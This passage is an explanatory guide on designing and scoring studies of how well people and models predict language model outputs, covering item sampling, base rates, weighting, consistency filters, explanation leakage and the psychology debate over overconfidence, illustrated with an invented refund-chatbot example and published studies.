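# How to design and score studies of how well people predict language model outputs

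## What these studies measure

In a behavior-forecasting study, researchers ask people to predict how a language model will respond to a particular input, run the model on that input, and measure how often or how closely the predictions match its output. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produces text in reply to text. Readers usually see the result as one figure, such as "people predicted the model's answers with 70% accuracy".

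Anyone who hands work to a model relies on a forecast of this sort, usually without stating it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, assume that people deploy a model where they believe it will answer correctly. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, show with a theoretical model that people who overestimate how closely a chatbot's choices match their own will delegate too much to it. Researchers who study explanations count an explanation of a model's answer as useful if people who read it then predict the model better, and they call this kind of predictability simulatability. Evaluators want to know whether anyone can predict a model's behavior before relying on it. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, note that a forecast about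 a single input can be used to decide whether a system should withhold its answer or send the case to a human reviewer, and that auditors can combine many such forecasts to describe the system as a whole.

### The parts of a study

In an invented example, a shop's chatbot handles 1,000 refund requests. Of these, 900 are routine (a late parcel, a wrong size) and 100 are odd (a customer wants money back on a gift card that a relative has already half spent). The chatbot approves 80% of all requests. Forecasters read each request and predict whether the chatbot will approve or refuse it. They are right on 95% of the routine requests and 40% of the odd ones. That makes 855 + 40 = 895 correct predictions, an accuracy of 89.5% across all requests.

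The chatbot is the target model, the language model whose outputs people try to predict. Each refund request is an item, a single prompt or situation to make a prediction about. The people who make the predictions are the forecasters. Language models can also be forecasters, and Levy and colleagues train them to do this.

A prediction can be one of two words, as in the shop example, or a probability, a rating, or an abstention. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a paper on the explanations that models give for their own answers, treats a person's idea of a model as a function that assigns to every new input either a predicted output or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "cannot tell". Whether a study allows abstention matters a good deal. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, required a guess from their human forecasters but let their machine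 forecasters abstain. In one condition, GPT-3.5-turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions and guessed on 57% of the items. It was right on 84% of its guesses, or 48% of all items if an abstention counts as a miss.

The recorded outcome is what the researchers write down as having happened. For the shop this is easy, because the log contains either an approval or a refusal. Free text needs a rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same. Levy and colleagues, for instance, extract the final answer from each output and compare only the answers, so two differently worded chains of reasoning count as a match if they reach the same answer.

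Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A run is one output drawn from the target model on one item. The recorded outcome can be the result of a single run, as in the shop's log, which holds one decision per request, or it can be a statistic over many runs. Levy and colleagues ran each prompt 10 times, and in one of their two tasks the quantity to forecast was how often other runs would repeat the answer already seen. Suppose the shop's chatbot would approve a certain odd request on 7 runs out of 10. "Will it approve?" and "How often will it approve?" are then different questions, and a forecaster who answers "yes" to the first will be wrong three times in ten because of chance.

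### Four kinds of prediction

Published studies ask forecasters for rather different things, and the word "predict" covers all of them.

Some studies ask people to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), an online game, asks players "How likely do you think GPT-4 is to answer the question below correctly?" Players reply with a number between 0 and 1. The questions can be as simple as naming the capital of France. Someone has to grade the model's answer as right or wrong before the forecast can be scored.

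Studies can also measure how well people predict which option a model will choose. He et al. asked people which move GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers can score these predictions against the model's actual choice, without grading that choice as correct or incorrect.

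Forecasters can also predict how strongly a model will show a trait. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people each write a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's manner, for a chatbot meant to give emotional support. The participants then rated from 0 to 10 how far their prompt would bring out each of eight traits, such as empathy. The researchers compared these ratings with scores calculated from the model's internal activations, not with ratings of the chatbot's replies. Each score measured how far the activations of the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pointed in a direction associated with the trait at the end of the system prompt. A participant could therefore be right about how the chatbot would talk and still miss the recorded score. When the researchers checked their scores against prompts written to express a trait at five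 set levels, the level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the score for the five best-measured traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. A poor forecast of hallucination may therefore be due as much to errors in the scores as to the forecaster's judgment.

The last kind concerns how an answer will change when the input changes. Hong and Roth showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a variant. In one of their illustrations, "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines this task formally. An input $x = (c, q)$ consists of a context and a question, and the model $M$ gives the answer $y = M(x)$. Replacing $q$ with a new question produces a changed input $x_{\rm cf}$. The forecaster sees $x$, $y$ and $x_{\rm cf}$ and tries to predict $M(x_{\rm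 cf})$. In a second phase the forecaster also sees an explanation of $y$, and any gain in accuracy counts as the explanation's contribution.

When a study asks whether a model's answer will change, participants can predict the same answer as before. Many of Hong and Roth's participants did this when the follow-up was close to a paraphrase of the original. The accuracy of this strategy equals the share of items on which the model's answer doesn't change, so if a study's variants rarely change the answer, nearly everyone will seem to predict the model well.

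A researcher could ask all four questions about a single refund request: whether the chatbot will apply the shop's policy correctly, whether it will approve the refund, how apologetic it will sound, and whether it would decide differently if the customer mentioned a lawyer. Someone who predicts one of these well may not predict the others well.

### Predicting the model and knowing the right answer

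In a section of their instructions marked "very important", Hong and Roth tell participants to guess what the model (called "the robot") will answer, even where they think it is wrong, and to set aside their own view of the truth.

Knowledge of the subject is easily mistaken for knowledge of the model. Imagine a set of yes/no questions of which the model gets 90% right. A person who knows every answer can score 90% at predicting the model by writing down the truth, without thinking about the model at all. That person will be wrong on the remaining 10%. It is therefore mostly the model's mistakes that let a study distinguish the two kinds of knowledge, and a model that makes few mistakes leaves the study with few useful items. Carlini's game partly addresses this problem by printing the right answer (Paris, in the easy case) under the question, so players only have to judge GPT-4 and don't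 need to know any geography.

People can also judge a model's answers on subjects they know little about. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both since replaced by newer models. Participants saw a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and then gave their own. With GPT-3.5, participants were right on 51% of questions and the model on 52%; with PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. They had little to add on the subject matter, but they could tell which answers were likely to be right when the model's wording conveyed its uncertainty accurately. Judging an answer they could see was easier than predicting from the question alone whether the model would get it right, and people deciding what to delegate often have only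 the question.

Questions about preferences have no right answer, and the prisoner's dilemma has none that holds for everyone. But forecasters still have their own preferences, and they may answer with what they would choose instead of predicting what the model would choose.

### What has to stand beside the figure

Without more information, the earlier claim that people predict a model with 70% accuracy could mean that they have real insight into the model, that they have none, or that they predict it less accurately than someone with no insight would.

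Interpreting an accuracy score starts with the base rate, which is how often the predicted outcome occurs across all the items. If the model answers 70% of the questions correctly, a forecaster who always predicts "correct" scores 70% without reading any of them. The same score reflects some understanding if the model is right half the time, but if it is right 90% of the time, the forecasters would have done much better by always predicting "correct". In the refund case, the base rate of approval is 80%, so always predicting approval gets 800 of 1,000 requests right, while the forecasters get 895. Reading the requests gained them 95 correct predictions per thousand, which is respectable but much less than someone who didn't know the base rate might assume from a score of 89.5%.

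An accuracy figure also depends heavily on the item population, the full set of cases it is meant to describe, as Hong and Roth's human study shows. They took 50 questions from StrategyQA, a collection of 2,780 yes/no questions that require some background reasoning, and produced seven follow-ups to each using seven different methods. Before seeing any explanation, 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level, predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly. Their accuracy was 36% on follow-ups that overturned an assumption in the original question and 82% on follow-ups that swapped one word of degree for another, such as "all" for "some".

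The same volunteers predicted the same model throughout, and the 61.4% is an average over seven types of follow-up, each weighted equally. The average would have been 78% with only the three easiest types, and 53% with only the three types that language models wrote freely. Nobody knows which mixture resembles the questions people actually ask GPT-4, so it is hard to say what any of these averages estimates. Hong and Roth's account of the human study also doesn't give the base rate (the share of follow-ups that GPT-4 answered with "yes"), the number of runs per question, or a dated version of the model, although an appendix does report how often each type of follow-up changed the model's answer.

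The version matters because models change under the same name and successors replace them quickly. Carlini's page now opens with a warning that its questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch and that current models probably behave very differently. A player who doubts that GPT-4 can solve some puzzle may be right about the launch version but wrong about the models available today. Studies therefore need to report each accuracy figure with the model's snapshot, meaning a dated and fixed version, rather than only its product name.

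Finally, the studies differ in what forecasters knew about the model. Hong and Roth's volunteers had already seen it answer a closely related question. He and colleagues showed participants the exact instructions the chatbot had received, but not which model it was. Vafa and colleagues asked for people's beliefs without naming a specific model. Forecasters who don't know which model they are predicting can rely only on their general idea of chatbots, so their score measures how well that idea fits. At the shop, a clerk who has watched the chatbot decide refunds for a month and a passer-by who has never used it might both score 89.5% on the same requests. That would be a remarkable score for the passer-by, but the shop might reasonably have hoped for a higher one from the clerk.

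## Choosing the items

The 89.5% figure at the refund shop describes all 1,000 requests because the forecasters predicted every one. Few studies can ask for that many predictions, so researchers usually pick some of the cases. How they pick them can change the accuracy figure by twenty points or more, even with the same forecasters and model.

### Drawing a sample

A study should begin by defining its population precisely enough that a stranger could decide whether a given case belongs to it. For example, the population could be "every refund request that customers sent to the chatbot in March" rather than just "refund requests." The definition must also specify whether a case counts once or as often as it occurs. If 300 customers send much the same message about a late parcel, a researcher who deletes the duplicates has switched from a population of requests to a population of kinds of request,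 in which late parcels make up only a tiny share.

The next step is to list everything in the population. The shop can use its log. Outsiders can seldom get the log of a general-purpose chatbot, so they use a benchmark, a published collection of test questions. That's reasonable as long as they limit their claim about accuracy to the benchmark's questions. Even careful sampling from the benchmark can't show whether the accuracy figure also applies to what people type into chatbots.

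The researcher then draws items from the list with a random-number generator and keeps the seed (the starting value that lets someone else repeat the draw). Choosing "a good mix" by hand is no substitute, because people tend to pick items that catch their eye and pass over ordinary ones, such as one about a customer who ordered the wrong size of sock.

A random draw of 100 requests would contain about ten odd ones, too few to learn much from. If the rare cases matter, the researcher can divide the list into groups, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. The groups must be based only on the requests, not on the chatbot's decisions. The shop's log already includes those decisions, so somebody should remove them before anyone sorts the requests into routine and odd.

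The researcher records each item's chance of being selected. With this record, the sample is representative in the sense that matters here, even if some items were more likely to be selected than others.

Last, before looking at any output, the researcher freezes the list and preregisters it by depositing a dated copy where nobody on the team can quietly alter it. The deposit should also hold the description of the population, the source of the list, the strata, each item's chance of selection, the seed and any rule for dropping items later. Someone who has seen the outputs knows which ones are surprising and can easily find a plausible reason to drop a dull item or add a striking one. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Hong and Roth mention a preregistered item list.

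### The price of surprises

Suppose the researcher at the shop finds routine requests tedious, so she samples all 100 odd requests but only 100 of the 900 routine ones. The forecasters' accuracy on each type is unchanged, so on average they get 95 of the routine requests and 40 of the odd ones right. That is 135 out of 200, or 67.5%, which is 22 points below their accuracy on the mix of requests that customers actually send.

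Because she recorded the chances of selection, she can repair this. Each item counts in proportion to the number of cases it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of selection:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\sum_i c_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction on item $i$ was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and $\pi_i$ is the item's chance of selection. A routine request had a one in nine chance of selection, so it counts nine times, while an odd request was certain to be selected and counts once. The numerator is 95 × 9 + 40 × 1 = 895, the denominator is 100 × 9 + 100 × 1 = 1,000, and the estimate is again 89.5%.

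The base rate needs the same treatment. If the chatbot approves 85% of routine requests and 35% of odd ones, it approves 80% overall but only 60% in the half-odd sample. If the researcher reports the raw accuracy of 67.5% beside the shop's overall approval rate of 80%, readers will conclude that the forecasters do worse than someone who always predicts approval, although the forecasters do better on the shop's actual mix of requests.

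Weighting can't help when the chances of selection are unknown. If the researcher had got the odd requests from a colleague who forwarded the funniest ones, she would have no $\pi_i$ to divide by. Weighting also can't make up for leaving out a kind of request that had no chance of selection.

### Question pairs that change minds

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to depart from random sampling. Vafa and colleagues, for example, wanted to know how people generalize, that is, what they expect of a model on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. They assembled 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. Of these tasks, 57 came from MMLU, a benchmark of questions on academic and practical subjects such as mathematics and law, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks are meant to be difficult for language models. They left out every question longer than 750 characters and six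 BIG-Bench Hard tasks that they judged too hard for people to understand.

Respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants, and each worked through 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, the respondent first estimated how likely a language model was to answer question $x$ correctly. The respondent then saw how a model had answered another question, $x'$, and could revise the estimate. The researchers recorded the change,

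$$\Delta = b(x \mid x') - b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the belief before and $b(x \mid x')$ the belief after.

In the first stage, which collected 8,805 responses, they paired questions at random. Most pairs produced no change in beliefs. For example, learning that a model knows a television sitcom doesn't change what people think of its arithmetic. Continuing at random would have spent most of the budget on such pairs, so the researchers switched to a bandit, a procedure that uses the results so far to decide what to sample next. After each of the seven stages, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its ranking and the rest from outside it. The seven stages produced 18,480 responses from 1,232 completed surveys of 15 responses each.

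A final stage supplied 492 pairs for testing, bringing the total to 18,972 examples. At least eight people responded to each test pair, and the researchers recorded the majority response as the outcome. They took two-thirds of these pairs from the top 1% of the bandit's ranking and one-third from the bottom 1%, hoping that half the pairs would change beliefs, and 43% did.

On this test set BERT reached an AUC of 0.81. AUC, a measure of discrimination, is the probability that a pair which changed beliefs gets a higher score than a pair which didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A rule that used only whether the model had answered $x'$ correctly reached 0.60. But the test pairs come from the two ends of the ranking and leave out the middle 98%, which presumably contains most of the close calls, so BERT's AUC would very likely be lower on pairs drawn at random. BERT also did better than much larger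 models, including Llama-2 and GPT-4, but the choice of pairs may have helped here too, because a BERT model produced the ranking used to select them.

The 18,972 examples also include no accuracy figure for human forecasters, because the unnamed model in the surveys was hypothetical and had no later answers to check respondents' predictions against.

To compare beliefs with real models, the researchers took 500 pairs drawn uniformly at random from the full pool and put the questions to eight models, all of them from 2023 or earlier. No people took part in this step. BERT's estimate of what a person would believe stood in for them. For a belief $b$ and an outcome $y$ (1 if the model answered correctly, 0 if it didn't), the score was

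$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

which they then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the model's wrong answers and represents a user who hands over a question only when at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ sure of a correct reply. For a user who needs to be 50% sure, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight, 0.569. For one who needs to be 99% sure it had the lowest, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca (7B) had the highest, 0.392.

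This reversal is the evidence for the paper's best-known claim, that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are costly because people overrate them. The evidence is thin because the gap between best and worst is 0.013, measured on 500 pairs with simulated forecasters, and the comparison has no margins of error. Vafa and colleagues don't report how many runs they did per question, what share of questions each model got right, or which dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they used.

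An appendix contains a separate, smaller study with real forecasts about both people and AI systems. Respondents saw an answer to one question and predicted whether the same source would get another right. They knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. The questions came from just two tasks, high school chemistry and logic puzzles about the order of three objects, and the analysis covers 585 pairs. The researchers sorted the predictions into three bands (below 30%, 30 to 70%, above 70%) and checked how often the answers in each band were correct. Respondents predicted people's answers better than models' answers. At the same high level of confidence, people usually succeeded more often than models, and respondents' low expectations were also more accurate for people. For models, confidence had no clear relation to success. Vafa and colleagues rightly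 limit the finding to these questions, models and respondents. They don't explain how they chose the 585 pairs.

None of these results describe the questions people ask chatbots in daily life, because every item came from a benchmark, and a good part of the pool came from one built to be hard. The random first stage does describe the benchmark pool, and it supports the finding that most answers don't change what people expect on other questions. The 500 random pairs describe the same pool, but they use BERT in place of people. The bandit's later pairs are useful for studying how people generalize when they do, which is why Vafa and colleagues collected them. The 43% from the test set is not a valid estimate of how often people change their minds.

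### Seven ways of asking again

Hong and Roth wanted to test predictions about follow-up questions. No list of such questions exists, so they had to create the items, and how they did so mattered more than anything else in the study.

Each of the 50 StrategyQA questions had seven follow-ups, for a total of 350. Three of the seven methods for creating them let a language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama-3.3) write freely. In a fourth, GPT-4 overturned an assumption in the original question. For example, one question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up asks the same about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of pins. The other methods were more mechanical: swapping a key term for a synonym or a broader word from a dictionary database, replacing a word of degree, and adding one or two supporting facts.

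The target model was GPT-4, which was already old when the paper appeared. The 28 volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently, guessed GPT-4's answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their score was simply the share of correct choices, and the study evaluated 100 questions for each kind of follow-up.

| How the follow-up was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Follow-ups that changed the model's answer |
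|---|---|---|---|
| Word of degree replaced | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Key term swapped | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Assumption overturned | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| All seven | 0.614 | 0.634 | |

The last column comes from a separate automatic evaluation, and Hong and Roth don't report it for the 50 questions alone, but it explains much of the pattern in the other columns. The volunteers did well on the three kinds of follow-up that changed the answer in 40% of cases or fewer, and poorly on the four kinds that changed it about half the time.

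The instructions used to write the items are also worth checking. When Hong and Roth had language models write follow-ups freely, they asked for a question whose answer the writer could "confidently guess" from the first answer. These items were supposed to be predictable, but people got between 46% and 58% of them right, about the same as chance. People did worse than chance on the overturned assumptions, for which Hong and Roth told GPT-4 to work out what would have to be different for the original answer to flip, and to put that into the question.

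The 61.4% in the bottom row weights the seven kinds of follow-up question equally, and weighting by selection probability can't correct that because the follow-ups weren't sampled from a larger set. A researcher with access to real conversations could sort the follow-up questions in them into these seven kinds and weight each kind's accuracy by how often it occurs, though many real follow-ups would probably fit none of the seven. Hong and Roth also don't explain how they picked the 50 starting questions. If they had drawn them at random from StrategyQA, each row of the table would at least be an estimate for that collection under one method of rewriting.

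### The quarrel over overconfidence

Psychologists argued for years about people's confidence in their own knowledge, and the argument bears on any claim that people overestimate what language models can do. In the standard experiment, participants choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. By the 1980s many experiments had found overconfidence, and warnings and rewards had done little to remove it.

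Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions was making people seem overconfident. They drew on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had argued for representative design, in which an experimenter samples the situations people face as well as the people. People learn which clues usually work in their environment. For example, a German asked which of two cities is larger may choose the one with a team in the top football league. In the late 1980s, this clue was right for 91% of the West German pairs in which only one city had such a team. But quiz writers like questions where the usual clues fail. "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" is a popular sort of question because nearly everyone gets it wrong, whereas the same question about Berlin and Rome would be too easy to be interesting. A person whose confidence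 matches the general reliability of the clues will therefore seem overconfident on the quiz.

To test this, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz to compare the populations of every possible pair, 300 questions in all. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They were right on 52.9% of the general-knowledge questions with an average confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. Their overconfidence on the questions about the randomly drawn cities was close to zero.

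Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin replied in 1992 that the city questions were easier. Accuracy was 72% on the cities and 53% on the quiz, and researchers already knew about the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence when they get easy. On their account, random sampling removed the overconfidence only by removing the hard questions. They supported this with questions comparing American states on population, voting rates and education. Accuracy was 68%, 51% and 49% respectively, and people were overconfident again. Gideon Keren, another critic, wrote in 1997 that enough studies had by then found overconfidence even with carefully randomized items.

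*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) compiled the available data on two-choice general-knowledge questions, with 95 results from selected questions and 35 from representative ones. It counted a set as representative only if researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population. Average confidence was 0.73 for both kinds of set, but average accuracy was 0.64 on the selected sets and 0.72 on the representative ones. Random sampling therefore removed nearly all of the average overconfidence, reducing it from 0.09 to 0.01.

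They also addressed the objection about difficulty by comparing only sets that were equally hard. With accuracy at 0.65 for both, overconfidence was 0.10 for selected questions and 0.05 for representative ones. Representative sampling therefore halved overconfidence, a smaller reduction than the overall averages suggest, although the comparison may be too strict. If quiz writers make questions hard by looking for cases where the usual clues fail, matching on difficulty removes part of the effect being studied.

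Juslin and colleagues also argue that much of the hard-easy effect is arithmetic, because the share of correct answers is used to measure difficulty and is also subtracted from confidence to get the overconfidence score. They illustrate this with four groups who are all truly 75% accurate and 75% confident. By luck, two groups score 80% and two score 70%. The lucky groups then look underconfident by five points on a test that seems easy, and the unlucky ones look overconfident by five points on a test that seems hard. The ends of the scale add to the problem, because any error in marking a number can only lower the rating of someone who is certain and raise the rating of someone who is guessing.

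In 17 representative samples from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each point of accuracy gained. After they corrected for both problems, the slope was 0.20, which they could not distinguish from zero. They warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied after another. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) derives mathematically when the effect must appear, and concludes that judges of all types show it in almost all cases. If so, researchers who find the effect learn very little from it about how a particular group of people thinks.

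As the critics said, and the matched comparison shows, random sampling doesn't eliminate overconfidence in every set of questions. But the older experiments couldn't show that people generally overrate their knowledge, because their questions weren't sampled from a defined population. A study of language models has the same problem if it uses questions chosen because the model is known to get them wrong. The forecasters rely on their sense of how the model usually does, the model does worse than usual, and the paper reports that people expect too much of AI. The results of Carlini's forecasting game, which invited surprising questions, could be explained this way. The reverse can happen when the questions are very easy, because forecasters who hedge a little will seem to underrate the model.

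### Filters that flatter the forecaster

Some researchers unintentionally inflate prediction accuracy by removing items on which the model is inconsistent. They run the model several times on each prompt, keep the prompts where it mostly gives the same answer, and discard the others as noise. Levy and colleagues, for example, use a 70% consistency filter. Filtering makes it clear what a correct prediction would be, but it also leaves the items that are easiest to predict.

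Suppose the shop's chatbot decides inconsistently on 100 of the 1,000 requests, and the forecasters predict half of those correctly. Dropping those 100 requests leaves 845 correct predictions out of 900 and raises accuracy from 89.5% to 93.9%. But the higher figure excludes requests that customers will still send and that the chatbot will still decide more or less by chance.

A filter of this kind changes the population, so the accuracy figure should be reported with a description of the new one, such as "requests on which the chatbot gave the same decision at least nine times in ten". Researchers who use a filter should fix the cutoff when they preregister the list, report how many items it removed, and give the accuracy with and without it. To give both figures, they need forecasts on the removed items too, so they have to apply the filter during analysis and not before forecasting starts.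 It also helps to use separate runs for the filter and for the recorded outcome. Otherwise a prompt that happened to give the same answer a few times in a row can pass the filter by chance, and the forecasts are then scored against those same answers.

Other exclusions have less visible effects. Vafa and colleagues removed long questions and tasks that people found hard to follow, which made the survey workable but limited it to questions that a stranger could understand quickly. A rule that drops answers nobody can grade as right or wrong may remove the model's strangest outputs, which are often the ones people least expect.

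### Hard items on purpose

Some studies need hard items. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff can foresee a chatbot's dangerous mistakes will learn little from a random sample that contains only two of them. A study comparing two ways of briefing forecasters needs items on which the forecasters can still improve. A researcher who wants to separate forecasters' knowledge of the model from their knowledge of the subject needs many items that the model gets wrong.

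The best way to get such items is to define them by a feature visible in the prompt and sample them at random. The shop could define odd requests as those that mention a gift card, a third party or a partly used product, take a random sample, and report that forecasters correctly predict the model's output for 40% of odd requests. This claim is sound, and anyone can identify which requests it covers. If the shop also has a sample of the other requests and knows that odd ones make up a tenth of the total, it can compute the overall figure.

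Choosing items because forecasters did badly on them in a pilot is riskier. Bad results are partly bad luck, so a new group will usually do somewhat better on the same items even if it understands the model no better. If a team gives the new group an explanation of the model and compares the two groups' scores, it will wrongly credit the explanation with that improvement. The team needs a control group that predicts the same items without the explanation.

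If researchers pick items by hand instead of sampling them from a population, the items can show that a failure exists but not how often people are wrong. For example, a study might present twelve requests that the chatbot refused even though nearly everybody expected it to approve them. Such examples can be very useful to whoever has to fix the chatbot.

Comparing two groups on the same hard items is fair to both, but the size of the difference still depends on the items. In Hong and Roth's study, showing people an explanation raised accuracy by six points on follow-ups with added facts and by two points on those with a changed word of degree, but lowered it by two points on those that GPT-3.5 wrote. The overall gain was two points, which is too small for a study of this size to estimate precisely. It would have been four points with only the three mechanical kinds of follow-up, and slightly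 below zero with only the three kinds that language models wrote freely.

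## Deciding what forecasters are shown

The forecasters at the refund shop read only each request. Hong and Roth's volunteers also read an earlier answer from the model, and later an explanation of that answer. Showing forecasters more information may raise their accuracy, but it also changes what the accuracy figure measures. What they are shown should depend on whose forecasts the researcher wants to describe. For example, a customer has seen only their own message, a clerk has seen a month of decisions, and an auditor may be able to try the chatbot.

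### What each piece of information tests

The shop's chatbot works from the customer's message, its standing instructions and perhaps the order history. Forecasters who see all of this have the same material as the model. If they see a summary instead ("customer wants money back on a part-used gift card"), their score also depends on what the summary's writer left out. Details that look trivial can have a large effect on the output. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a script containing a small random-number function. The model misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 runs when the two parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A summary of that prompt would almost certainly have left out the parameter names.

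Naming the model instead of calling it "an AI" lets forecasters use what they know about that model, including its reputation. A researcher can measure how much the name helps them predict by showing it to a random half of the forecasters.

Showing forecasters past outputs makes the study a test of how well they learn from examples. Researchers should draw these examples at random and keep them separate from the items to be predicted. Ten past decisions from the shop's log will also show forecasters that the chatbot approves roughly eight requests in ten. They can use this base rate to improve their predictions without learning which requests the chatbot refuses. Telling all forecasters the base rate, including a comparison group that sees no examples, removes this advantage.

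Feedback after each item has a similar effect to showing examples, except that the examples arrive one at a time. Accuracy then changes over the session, so a single average doesn't show how well forecasters do at the start or after practice. Researchers should give each forecaster the items in a different random order and report accuracy on early and late items separately.

If forecasters read an explanation, the study tests the explanation, and it needs other forecasters who predict the same items without one.

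A forecaster who has access to the model can submit the item and copy the answer. Karvonen and colleagues used language models as forecasters and barred them from changing the prompt or intervening in the target model's internals. Either would have come close to running the experiment whose result the forecasters had to predict. A study can still allow a fixed number of queries on other prompts and log them all, but it then measures how well people investigate a model.

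Karvonen and colleagues found that neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it. They trained both models on identical data to predict how edits to a prompt would change Qwen's behavior, and then did the same for Llama's behavior.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two prediction tasks in a 2017 paper on interpretable machine learning, and Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tried both with human participants in 2020. In forward simulation, the forecaster sees an input and predicts the output, as at the refund shop. In counterfactual simulation, as researchers now usually run it, the forecaster sees the model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a variant, as Hong and Roth's volunteers did. For example, a clerk who has watched the chatbot refuse a refund on a half-spent gift card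 might predict what it would do if the customer had spent nothing.

Forward simulation suits questions about delegation, and counterfactual simulation suits questions about what people learn from an answer or an explanation. Counterfactual simulation also requires clear labels. Hong and Roth told volunteers in their guidelines that the second phase would show the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but the text on the screen explained the first answer and ended by repeating it. A volunteer who took the guidelines literally would have copied that answer.

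### When the explanation gives away the answer

In a forward simulation, an explanation can reveal the output that forecasters are asked to predict, which researchers call leakage. Suppose forecasters read a refund request along with the chatbot's explanation, "The card has been used, so I can't return the money." They will correctly predict a refusal without having learned anything about how the chatbot decides.

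Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure that allows for it. It needs three predictions for every item: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both together. An explanation counts as leaking if the forecaster can predict the output from the explanation alone. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the prediction from both is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone. The leakage-adjusted score is

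$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{not leaking}}(a_i-b_i)+\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\ \text{leaking}}(a_i-b_i)\right],$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of non-leaking and leaking explanations.

Suppose a study uses 100 refund requests, and the explanations leak on 80 of them. On those 80, forecasters get 60 right from the request alone and all 80 right with the explanation, a gain of 25 percentage points. On the other 20, they get 15 right from the request alone and 11 with the explanation, a loss of 20 points. Overall accuracy rises 16 points, from 75% to 91%, but the adjusted score, which averages the changes in the two groups, is only (25 − 20)/2 = 2.5 points.

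Hase and colleagues found gaps of this kind in real data. They used about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, with versions of T5, a small language model of the time, as both target and forecaster. With one version's explanations, the forecaster was 92.3% accurate, slightly above the 90.1% it reached with explanations people had written for their own answers. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model's explanations, within the margin of error of zero, and 14.7 for the human ones.

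Leaking doesn't make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in the other. When 97% of explanations leak, half of the adjusted score depends on the remaining 3% of items. The measure also works poorly for yes/no outputs, because a forecaster who learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the output correctly half the time, and each correct guess will count as a leak.

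With human forecasters, the three predictions for each item have to come from different people, because someone who has read an explanation can't predict as if they hadn't. Hase and two colleagues checked 600 items by hand this way, which took 1,800 responses.

### Hummingbirds, peas and dollar bills

Counterfactual simulation largely avoids leakage, because forecasters see the model's explanation for one input and predict its answer to a different one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* applied it to free-text explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, readers will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The study measured how often such expectations were right.

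The target model first answered a StrategyQA question and explained its answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote ten follow-up questions per explanation. For each follow-up, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged what answer the explanation implied. They had to accept the model's claims even if false, use common sense for anything missing, and abstain if the explanation implied no answer. Among the follow-ups for which people inferred an answer, precision was the share where that answer matched the model's actual answer.

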